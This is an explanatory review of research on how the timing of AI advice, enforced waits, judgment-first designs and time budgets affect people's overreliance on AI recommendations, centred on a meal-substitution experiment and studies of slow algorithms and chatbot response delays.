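# Delayed advice, enforced waits and time budgets as ways to reduce hurried acceptance of AI recommendations

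## How the timing of AI advice affects whether people accept it

AI decision support software recommends answers to people who make the final decision, such as doctors diagnosing a patient or bank officers deciding on a loan. The software usually shows its recommendation with the case, before the person has answered, which is known as AI-first. People who work this way often accept wrong recommendations, including some errors they would have avoided alone. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tried to prevent this by delaying the advice, hiding it until the person asks for it, requiring an answer before showing it, or limiting the time for each case.

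In a task from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people look at a photograph of a meal, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute that has less carbohydrate but tastes similar. A simulated AI recommends a replacement, but for some meals it fails to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommends replacing the ingredient with the second most, which had little to begin with. On a plate of rice, chicken and green beans, for example, the AI might miss the rice and recommend replacing the green beans.

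Under AI-first, the person sees the photograph next to a list of recognised ingredients and a sensible-looking swap for the beans. The list omits the rice, and someone in a hurry may accept the swap without asking which item is the starchiest. Under judgment-first, the same person has to record an answer from the photograph alone before seeing the suggestion, and may well pick the rice. The suggestion then contradicts that answer, and the person can accept the swap only by abandoning it.

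Asking for the person's judgment first can also do harm. If the person picks the chicken and the AI then correctly points to the rice, the person may defend their wrong answer.

### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong recommendations that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its correct recommendations that they refuse. If an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a person accepts its advice in 12 of those 20, overreliance is 60%. If the same person refuses 8 of the 80 correct recommendations, underreliance is 10%.

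Overall accuracy can hide both figures. Suppose each case has only two possible answers, so that refusing a wrong recommendation means giving the right answer. The person just described gets 72 + 8 = 80 cases right. Somebody who accepts every recommendation unread also gets 80 right, with overreliance of 100% and underreliance of zero. In general,

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o),

where a is the share of cases on which the AI is right, u is underreliance and o is overreliance. A design that lowers o and raises u can leave the total where it was, and the more accurate the AI, the smaller the rise in u that cancels a given fall in o.

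The two people have equal totals, but the one who accepts all the AI's advice contributes nothing and so can never achieve complementarity, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, warn that overreliance in high-stakes work can also reinforce a machine's biases while a human appears to be in charge.

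When a case has more than two possible answers, as with the meals, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues therefore sort responses to wrong advice into agreement with the AI, a different wrong answer, and the right answer.

A further difficulty is that agreement with the AI is not quite the same thing as reliance on it. A person who would have picked the beans unaided, and who then agrees with the AI about the beans, counts as overreliant on the simple measure although the advice changed nothing. A stricter scheme, set out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), starts from the person's first answer:

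| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the upper row in which the person keeps their first answer, and relative AI reliance is the share in the lower row in which the person switches. Both ratios exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because these don't show whether the person relied on the AI. But *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, counts any agreement with correct output as "correct AI reliance", even when the person already had the right answer. Figures with the same name may therefore measure different things, and a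 review of the field's measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found three views of reliance in common use.

For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) defines as

(second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75. Zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. The figure measures how far people move but doesn't measure whether they should have.

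These stricter measures need a first answer, which makes it hard to compare AI-first with judgment-first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes in its benchmark that the researcher knows what the person would have predicted before seeing the advice. Under AI-first there is no such record, and asking for one turns the design into judgment-first. Comparisons of timing therefore tend to measure only how often people agree with wrong advice. The best remedy is probably to have a separate group answer the same cases without AI, which shows how often people make those mistakes on their own.

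Zero overreliance is not always a sensible target. Passi and colleagues repeat an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time and feels unsure receives advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the advice is the better policy. Almost all experiments grade reliance by outcome, which counts accepting one of the AI's rare errors as a failure. Grading by strategy would not, because it depends on whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better.

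### Why people accept advice too quickly

The designs rest on three accounts of what goes wrong, and these do not always recommend the same remedy.

The timing of AI advice may affect whether people accept it through anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. When the AI's answer comes first, the person starts from it and looks for reasons to move away. Having the person answer first removes that anchor, but their own answer then becomes one. If anchoring is the main cause of overreliance, making people answer first should reduce it but also make them slower to accept correct advice.

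Buçinca and colleagues build on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Most daily decisions rely on System 1 and mostly turn out well, and its pattern recognition is part of expertise. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom analyse each AI recommendation. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. This would explain why adding explanations often disappoints designers. An explanation helps only people who work through it, and those relying on System 1 may take its mere presence as a sign of competence. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, also says in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that explanations can produce an illusion of understanding. The remedy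 is then to interrupt the habit at the moment of decision.

Vasconcelos and colleagues object that both accounts make overreliance seem an unavoidable feature of the mind. Yet people do not send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, and they overrule a voice assistant that has misheard them. In their view, a person decides, perhaps without noticing, whether to do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. People weigh the effort and time each option takes against the accuracy or reward it brings, and choose the one that seems to offer the best return.

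In a simplified model, checking an AI's recommendation is worthwhile when e × d × B is greater than c, where e is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check would correct the error, B is the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. If the AI errs one time in ten, a check corrects half of its errors and a right answer is worth £10, then a check is worth at most 50p of effort. When checking would take more effort than it is worth, accepting the recommendation unread may be reasonable, and this will happen more often as the AI improves.

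This account focuses on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Passi and colleagues use the example of an AI that reports whether a path runs through a maze. A person can check the answer at a glance if the AI draws the path, but must solve the maze if it answers only yes or no. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations have failed in many experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. They also expect people to differ, since some find effort more burdensome than others do. One such difference is need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire.

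The accounts imply different effects for a pause. On the anchoring account, a pause after the advice appears should achieve little because it leaves the anchor in place, while a pause before the advice helps if the person forms an answer in the meantime. On the dual-process account, either pause might break the habit of quick acceptance. On the cost-benefit account, a pause means that people no longer save time by accepting at once, but thinking remains as tiring as before, and people who dislike it may just wait without thinking.

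### Six designs, from the mildest to the strictest

Most of these designs are cognitive forcing functions, which are steps built into the moment of decision to interrupt quick, habitual judgment and prompt analysis. The idea comes from clinical diagnosis, particularly the work of the physician Pat Croskerry. *Identifying safe care processes when GPs work in or alongside emergency departments* recounts how he applied dual-process theory to the biases of emergency medicine. Clinical versions include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Researchers have tested such tools on doctors, including in a trial by O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*.

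A person with AI support looks at the case, forms an answer, sees the advice, compares the two and makes a final decision. Delayed advice, enforced waits and time budgets differ in which of these steps they slow and how much control they leave the person.

Advice on demand hides the recommendation until the person asks for it. This adds only a click before the person sees the advice and doesn't slow any other step. Buçinca and colleagues reasoned that people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their own idea, and that someone who has asked for advice is more likely to engage with it. However, a person can still click immediately on every case.

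An enforced wait makes people spend time before they can accept AI advice. In one version, the advice appears after a fixed delay. In another, it appears at once, but people cannot accept it until some seconds have passed. The first version is meant to give people time to form a guess and then test the advice against it, though it doesn't require them to do so.

In a judgment-first design, also called "update" or "AI-after", the person must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice and may then revise it. Buçinca and colleagues expected that people whose answer differed from the AI's would become curious about its reasons. However, a person who means to copy the AI can enter a placeholder answer in the first round.

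With conditional advice, the person also answers first, but the AI's recommendation appears only if it contradicts that answer. The person therefore reconsiders before giving a final answer only when the two disagree, which saves time on the other cases. If no recommendation appears, the person can infer that the AI agrees. When both have made the same mistake, nothing prompts the person to reconsider.

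Requiring people to explain their decision before the system records it delays their final commitment. Designers can require an explanation for accepting the AI's advice, rejecting it, or both.

Time budgets constrain people more than delayed advice or enforced waits do, because they set the pace of the entire decision. A rule divides a limited amount of time among the cases, such as by allowing more seconds when the AI's confidence is low, so people no longer choose which cases to think about longest. A time budget can also hurry people, because giving doubtful cases more time leaves less for the others.

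Stricter designs do not reliably work better. Passi and colleagues caution that forcing functions can make people rely too little on the AI, by adding mental work and lowering their opinion of its output. People's tolerance for friction probably depends on the setting. Riva expects doctors and lawyers to accept more of it than consumers, who in his view usually abandon systems that make them think hard.

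### When the friction falls on refusal

Software in everyday use can make rejecting a recommendation harder than accepting it, whereas the measures described so far add friction to acceptance or to both choices equally. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called IPIC ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases") to recommend cases for officials to act on. Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to its October 2024 report, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must provide an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, which makes a hasty acceptance harder to undo.

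This is a poor arrangement on the cost-benefit account, because an official who suspects an error must put effort into finding it and then explaining it, while accepting the recommendation requires neither. Privacy International argues that officials with targets to meet and a backlog of cases have a strong incentive to rubber-stamp recommendations.

The Home Office, however, told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information regulator, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Its submissions, quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), added that an accepted recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in a separate casework system, so acting on one takes an extra step. The ministry also said that IPIC applies fixed rules and is not a trained model, and that it suggests which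 case to consider next, never whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted this description in a ruling about which documents the ministry could withhold.

Privacy International infers the pressure to accept from the design and gives no acceptance rates, so this doesn't establish how officials behave. The rule may also have an ordinary administrative purpose, since explained rejections can show the people who maintain IPIC where its rules go wrong. Asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation would preserve that record and remove the imbalance, but it would add work to every case, including the many in which the recommendation is presumably sound.

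## An experiment on meals that made people decide first, ask for advice or wait

Before the meal experiment, Green and Chen (2019) recruited workers for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each worker 40 short profiles. In one version of the study, 1,156 workers estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. In the other, 732 workers estimated the chance that a borrower would default. An algorithm trained on past cases had made the same estimates.

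Some workers never saw the algorithm's estimate, some worked AI-first and some worked judgment-first. Three other groups saw the estimate already filled in as their answer, or with an explanation, or followed by the true outcome of the case. Green and Chen scored each estimate as

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A worker who gave a 30% chance of default to someone who then repaid the loan scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

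| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgment-first, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judgment-first, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Average for the algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judgment-first was the only one of the four alternatives that beat the plain AI-first display in both versions, and the only one that beat it at all. The margins were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. They look larger as a share of the gap between unaided workers and the algorithm. For defendants, judgment-first closed 60% of that gap, while AI-first closed 46%.

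Surprisingly, workers in the judgment-first group did much better on their first estimates (third row of the table) than unaided workers, although they had no more help on that case. They did almost as well as people who could see the algorithm's answer. Green and Chen concluded that seeing the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases had trained them. By the figures in the table, about two thirds of the group's advantage over unaided workers on defendants, and three quarters on loans, was there before they saw the advice. Buçinca and colleagues later cited this study as evidence of anchoring, but a good part of the improvement seems to have come from learning.

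Judging first also did not teach people when to distrust the algorithm. How far the judgment-first workers moved towards its estimate was unrelated to how good the estimate was, and they tended to rate the algorithm as more accurate when it had done worse on their cases. Across the designs, the groups that copied its figure more often also scored higher. The study therefore gives no reason to think that judging first worked by making people rely on the algorithm less.

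Having workers judge the risk before they saw the algorithm's rating made them treat black and white defendants more evenly. When the algorithm rated the risk higher than unaided workers did, workers who saw its rating first moved 50% of the way towards it for black defendants but only 12% for white defendants, a gap of 38 percentage points. Among workers who judged first, the gap was 7 points.

### Five ways of showing the same advice

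It is easier to tell whether someone accepted advice in the meal task than in a risk estimate, which can shift by degrees, because a person either agrees with the AI about which ingredient to remove or does not. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 Mechanical Turk workers and kept 199. Each worker completed two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was for practice, and the simulated AI was wrong on three of the other 12 (75% accuracy).

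Workers chose one of about ten ingredients to remove, then one of about ten possible replacements. Someone choosing at random would find the main source of carbohydrate 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time. The best replacement was the one with the highest harmonic mean of two quantities: the cut in carbohydrate and the similarity in taste to the original ingredient. Similarity was the number of flavour molecules the two ingredients share divided by the number found in either. Most people can see that rice is starchy, but few could guess which of ten substitutes this formula ranks first, so the choice of what to remove is the better test of whether people noticed the AI's mistake.

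One group of workers saw only the photograph and the lists. Two designs were AI-first. The first showed workers the ingredients the AI had recognised and its top four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. The second also showed the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low.

The three forcing designs (advice on demand, judgment-first and an enforced wait) gave the same advice and explanation at different moments. During the 30-second wait, workers saw a message that the AI was processing the image, an idea taken from an earlier study of a slow algorithm. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment tests the effect of adding forcing to explanations.

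### What forcing gained, and what it seems to have cost

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meals on which the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All meals** | | | |
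| Found the main carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong advice made workers much less accurate. Without the AI, they found the main source on about half of these meals. When the screen showed a wrong suggestion with an explanation, they found it 8% of the time, slightly worse than choosing from the list at random. The forcing designs recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost because workers agreed with the AI less often, and the share of other wrong answers hardly changed. Forcing also raised the share of right answers on the whole decision, but the fall in agreement with the AI, from 30% to 26%, was not significant.

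Over all meals, the forcing designs did no better than the explanation designs. The paper's tables don't give separate results for the meals on which the AI was right, but the totals allow an estimate. With the explanation designs, people found the main source on 56% of all meals and on 8% of the quarter where the AI was wrong. If x is the percentage for the other three quarters, then 56 = 0.75x + 0.25 × 8, which makes x about 72%. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered the result by about five points on the meals where the AI was right, which cancels most of the 19-point gain on the remaining quarter. The published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted, so the five points are approximate and could be partly chance, but the totals could not be level without some such loss.

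Neither group came near complementarity. A worker who copied every suggestion would have found the main source on 75% of meals, while workers with forcing found it on 57%. Workers accepted a lot of bad advice and also rejected or missed a fair amount of good advice.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, but this is only weak evidence that they work equally well. The comparison between forcing and explanations used 663 answers to wrong advice. If these were split equally among the designs, each design had about 44 people giving three answers each. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real difference between waiting half a minute and clicking a button.

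The designs add very different amounts of time. The enforced wait adds six and a half minutes to a block of 13 meals, in a study that took people 15 minutes on average. Advice on demand adds a click, and judgment-first adds the time it takes to make the decision again. Buçinca and colleagues report no decision times, so their results cannot be used to calculate how many errors each design prevented per minute of extra work.

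### Do people dislike what helps them?

The paper is also often cited for the finding, stated in its abstract, that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. After each block, workers rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Explanation designs | Forcing designs | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
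| I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| I found this task difficult | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| The system was complex | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

On average, workers found the forcing designs more complex. They did not find the task harder, and the slightly lower scores for trust and preference could be due to chance. The designs within each group did not differ significantly on any rating, so the ratings do not support ranking the designs from most effective and least liked to least effective and most liked.

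Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is, but their evidence is mainly correlational. Workers who did better on meals where the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and to be less keen to use it again. Those who found the task harder were also better at spotting the main source in these meals.

The correlation has a simpler possible explanation. Someone who notices that the AI has missed the rice learns that it makes mistakes and will naturally trust it less, while someone who accepts the swap for the green beans without noticing a problem has no reason to. The correlation would then appear even if everyone used the same design. Lower trust would also be a sign of good judgment, since the AI is wrong on a quarter of meals.

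Later accounts state the finding more firmly than the results support. Communications of the ACM quotes or paraphrases Buçinca as saying that participants disliked the interventions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that people often perceived the most effective ones as frustrating, complex or cumbersome, but the experiment's questionnaire had no question about frustration, and only the complexity rating differed.

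Ghosh and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before deciding whether to accept its draft. Some first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort, which suggests that a useful interruption need not feel like a burden. People nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful. Ratings were again a poor guide to what worked, though not because people resented the questions that helped them.

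### Who gained

Buçinca and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to be more helpful to people who enjoy thinking than to people who do not. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split the workers into two groups at the median score.

| Meals on which the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
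|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got the whole decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

Only the high group improved significantly on the whole decision. The paper concludes that forcing might therefore widen the gap between people who like effortful thinking and people who don't. But both groups became significantly better, by 21 and 17 points, at finding the main source, the step the AI had got wrong.

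The groups differ at the next step, choosing a substitute. Once a worker has rejected the AI's ingredient and chosen the rice, the AI's suggested replacements don't help, because they were meant for the beans. Under forcing, the high group picked the best substitute in roughly 11 of every 29 cases where they had found the source, and the low group in roughly 6 of every 26. This looks like a difference in skill or patience at choosing substitutes, and it is weak evidence of who escapes the AI's influence.

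Even the gap on the whole decision is uncertain. One group's gain was significant and the other's was not, but that does not show that the two gains differ. The gains were nine points and three points, and the reported standard error of each average is about two points. By a rough calculation that treats the averages as independent, the six-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about four points, so chance could quite easily produce it.

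In the last two rows, the high group agreed with the AI's mistakes more often than the low group when given explanations (77% against 50%), while the low group made more mistakes of its own. This is surprising if overreliance comes from avoiding thought. People with a high need for cognition may have read the advice more carefully and been misled by it, while some of the others may have paid little attention to either the advice or the meal.

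The high group also liked forcing less than explanations. Their trust in the AI fell significantly, from 3.89 with explanations to 3.56 with forcing, as did their wish to use the system again, from 3.75 to 3.44. The low group's ratings did not change significantly. This is the paper's best evidence of a conflict between how much forcing helps people and how much they like it, but it concerns only half of the workers. Buçinca and colleagues took it as a hopeful sign that people who enjoy thinking less might accept stricter designs and benefit more from them. Later work, including *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explores fitting the support to the user.

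Evidence from other studies on whether need for cognition matters is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in the trait. That fits the worry about unequal benefit, although the designs also failed overall. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in the trait.

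### Crowd workers and a convenient kind of error

Buçinca and colleagues name the single, low-stakes task as a key limitation. They chose nutrition because judges and doctors are hard to recruit. They are fairly confident that the results generalise, because experts also take mental shortcuts in critical decisions. This gives reason to expect experts to over-rely on AI, but less reason to expect a 30-second wait to correct it, since a doctor's shortcuts come from years of practice, while a crowd worker's may come from wanting to finish.

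Some of the workers were not trying hard. The researchers removed 49 of the original 260 because, on more than 55% of the questions, they had chosen to replace an ingredient that was not on the plate. Everyone received $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the top performer in each batch won a further $3, so most workers had little to gain by being careful. A pause may help people who are rushing more than people who are already concentrating.

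Each person also saw only three wrong suggestions per block, so one answer determined a third of their score for that block. The averages across people are steadier, but they describe reactions to a handful of errors in a short session. They cannot show whether people would still think during the wait after a month of such waits. De Jong (2026) raises the same concern about the whole field in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, suggesting that people may learn to respond to such prompts automatically, as they learn to dismiss repeated security warnings.

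A more serious objection is that the researchers picked meals in which the ingredient the AI missed had far more carbohydrate than the rest. Anyone who looked at the plate for a few seconds with the right question in mind had a good chance of seeing the error, which favours a design that gets people to look. A real system that misjudged the dose of a drug, for example, might make errors that people without the relevant knowledge couldn't see however long they looked.

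The same choice made the explanations less useful. They gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of each replacement for the beans, but the mistake was choosing to replace the beans at all. The list of recognised ingredients could reveal this, but only to someone who compared it with the photograph and noticed what was missing. The 8% in the explanation designs therefore shows how people do when the explanation doesn't address the mistake. Explanations of the doubtful step itself might work much better.

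### When is it news that stopping to think helps?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people interpret data, raised a different doubt in a 2022 blog post. Researchers keep finding that interrupting people improves their decisions, whether they are sharing news stories, responding to security warnings or taking advice from an AI. Hullman admits that such results disappoint her at first because the remedy seems so simple. She thinks this reaction is partly unfair, since the problems matter and a simple remedy can still work. But she is wary of small nudges with big effects, because they can hide the different reasons people don't think. The harder cases are probably those in which people do think, but start from mistaken beliefs.

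She proposes treating the effect of an interruption as a baseline. That effect estimates how much of the problem comes from inattention, and anyone who proposes a more elaborate explanation or display should have to show that it works better than making people stop. Otherwise people may credit a new design with an improvement that came from the interruption.

On this view, the meal experiment gives a baseline. Simple interruptions recovered a little under half of the loss caused by wrong advice, and a more sophisticated interface for the same task would need to do better. The rest of the loss is harder to interpret. People who still followed the wrong advice may have thought about the meal and found the AI's answer convincing, or they may have spent the 30 seconds looking at something else. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure what people did during the pause, so the baseline doesn't separate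 how much attention helps from how often the designs secured it.

### Showing part of the answer

Designers can also make people think by leaving part of the work to them. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by links of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received an AI-suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation was the forcing function because people had to work out the rest themselves.

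In these tasks, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations, which included the material that the forcing design withheld, reduced it more. Without the full-explanation group, the study would have looked like another success for cognitive forcing.

The effort of checking can explain this result, which does not fit well with the idea that explanations fail because people don't engage with them. Suppose an AI says that the shortest path is 14 units long. If the whole path is drawn, a person can add up the links and look for a shorter one. If only half is drawn, they have to find the rest before they can check anything. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total, which found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.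 A complete path meets that condition. The flavour scores in the meal experiment did not help people check the step that had gone wrong.

People high in need for cognition again did better and gained more from the explanations. Task difficulty also mattered. According to de Jong's later summary, people engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to work out the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. In the meal experiment, half of the workers could find the starchiest item without help in cases where the AI would have misled them, so a pause gave many of them time to use what they already knew. On a problem that few people can solve alone, the same pause would leave most of them waiting for the answer.

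## What happens when the algorithm is simply slower

People in the meal experiment did not have to do anything during the 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues took the idea from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which tested the effect of speed by itself.

A wait gives people time to form their own view of the case, which they can then compare with the advice. They may also take the machine's slowness as a sign of careful work or of difficulty.

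Thinking about the case while they wait should help people tell good advice from bad, whereas a change in how much they trust the algorithm should make them accept more of both or less of both.

| Effect of the wait | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People think about the case | More | Less |
| People trust the machine more | More | More |
| People trust the machine less | Less | Less |
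| People just wait | No change | No change |

### People who followed good algorithms more and bad ones less

Park and colleagues ran a series of studies, some online and some in person, in which people made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm. Different groups worked with faster or slower algorithms. The main outcome was how much people used the advice in their own judgments, although the paper's title suggests it was a rating of the algorithm's accuracy. People given a slower algorithm followed its advice more if the algorithm was good and somewhat less if it was bad.

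This matches the first row of the table, and a change in trust alone wouldn't produce it. But the wait may have both helped people think and raised their trust a little. The two effects would then add up for good algorithms and partly cancel for bad ones, which would explain why people followed the bad ones only "somewhat" less.

In interviews, in-person participants said they used the wait to think about the task, considering how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate and comparing the two. In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on the same studies, Park (2020) argues from this that designers should question their habit of making everything faster. Park and colleagues suggest that a quick response suits a word processor, but a slower one may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps someone decide on parole.

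Parole decisions are very different from the picture task in the experiment. People can usually judge a picture for themselves, so they have an estimate to compare with the algorithm's. Someone predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend may have only a vague impression, and another half minute may not improve it. People in a laboratory also have little else to do while they wait, whereas an official with a backlog can turn to another file.

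### Slow forecasts and slow chatbots

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies, with 1,928 people in total, on what people infer from slowness. In one typical study, 486 people imagined working as sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read that some forecasts had come "immediately" and others "after a long pause", and rated each one's accuracy from 1 to 7.

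| Average accuracy rating | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From a colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| From the algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness helped the colleague a lot and hurt the algorithm slightly. People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but 81% thought forecasting sales was difficult for a human and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues conclude that effort counts in a forecaster's favour only when the task seems to need it. In two smaller studies, they told people that some predictions were very difficult because little information was available. Averaged across human and algorithmic forecasters, people rated slow answers as more accurate than fast ones for those predictions.

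Distrust of slow algorithms also seems to grow with experience. In another study, 236 people rated StatCast's predictions for 12 football matches. Every prediction was described as fast to one group and slow to the other. The slow group's ratings were 0.44 points lower than the fast group's on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the last. An official who uses slow software every day might therefore trust it less over time, whatever the quality of its advice. In a further study of sports predictions, Efendić and colleagues offered a reward, and people were again more willing to rely on quick predictions.

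Six years later, a chatbot experiment seemed to find the opposite. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to complete three short tasks with help from GPT-4o, then the free ChatGPT model. Half the participants created something new, such as a slogan, and half gave advice, such as whether a job offer was better than a promotion. The first word of each chatbot answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed speed.

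On a seven-point scale, people rated the thoughtfulness of the chatbot's answers at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The length of the delay made no significant difference to trust, mental workload or how people used the chatbot.

These effects are small, and because Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, some could be significant by chance. A strict correction for seven tests would require a p-value of about 0.007 or less. The p-value for thoughtfulness is right at that limit, and the one for usefulness (0.028) is above it.

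The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Calling an answer "thoughtful" is close to saying it took effort, and Efendić and colleagues also found that people credit a slow algorithm with more effort. The papers disagree about whether that effort makes the result better. People may think a computer should forecast sales instantly but needs time to advise a friend on a change of career. They may also have learned from newer chatbots, which offer a quick mode and a slower, more careful one, that a longer wait can bring a better answer.

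The methods also differ. Efendić and colleagues mostly described delays in words and showed the same person fast and slow forecasts, which draws attention to speed. Tan and colleagues made people wait through the delay, and each person experienced only one length. About a third of those who waited 9 seconds, and a fifth of those who waited 20, said there had been no delay.

The form of the conversation probably also matters. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people who talked with animated characters rated them as less competent when they replied more slowly. People may interpret a pause in a spoken conversation as a malfunction, even if they would take it for thought in a written chat.

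The studies by Efendić and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues show how slowness changes people's opinion of a machine, but neither measured whether people accepted wrong advice more often than right advice. Only Park and colleagues' studies show whether slowness changes how well people use the machine's advice.

### Does the wait itself earn trust?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied response delays outside the laboratory, using a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Busy servers delayed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage in the votes. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. With each doubling, visitors became 1.3 percentage points less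 likely to ask a second question.

How the text appeared on the screen mattered much more. The site sometimes reused a stored answer and displayed it all at once, while other visitors watched the same text appear gradually. The text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also rated the instant version less complete and more often called it incorrect.

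Chen and colleagues relate this to the "labor illusion", people's tendency to value a service more when they can see it working. In Buell and Norton's original experiments, people who saw a simulated travel website list the airlines it was searching valued the service more than people who received the same results immediately. Longer waits did not add to the effect, and tended to reduce it.

This is a problem for the kind of wait used in the meal experiment, where a message told participants that the AI was processing the image. The pause was meant to encourage people to think for themselves, but the message may have suggested that the AI was thinking hard for them. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their "thinking", took thinking time as a sign of effort. Those who used a chatbot presented as an expert described trusting its suggestions more and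 being more willing to accept them.

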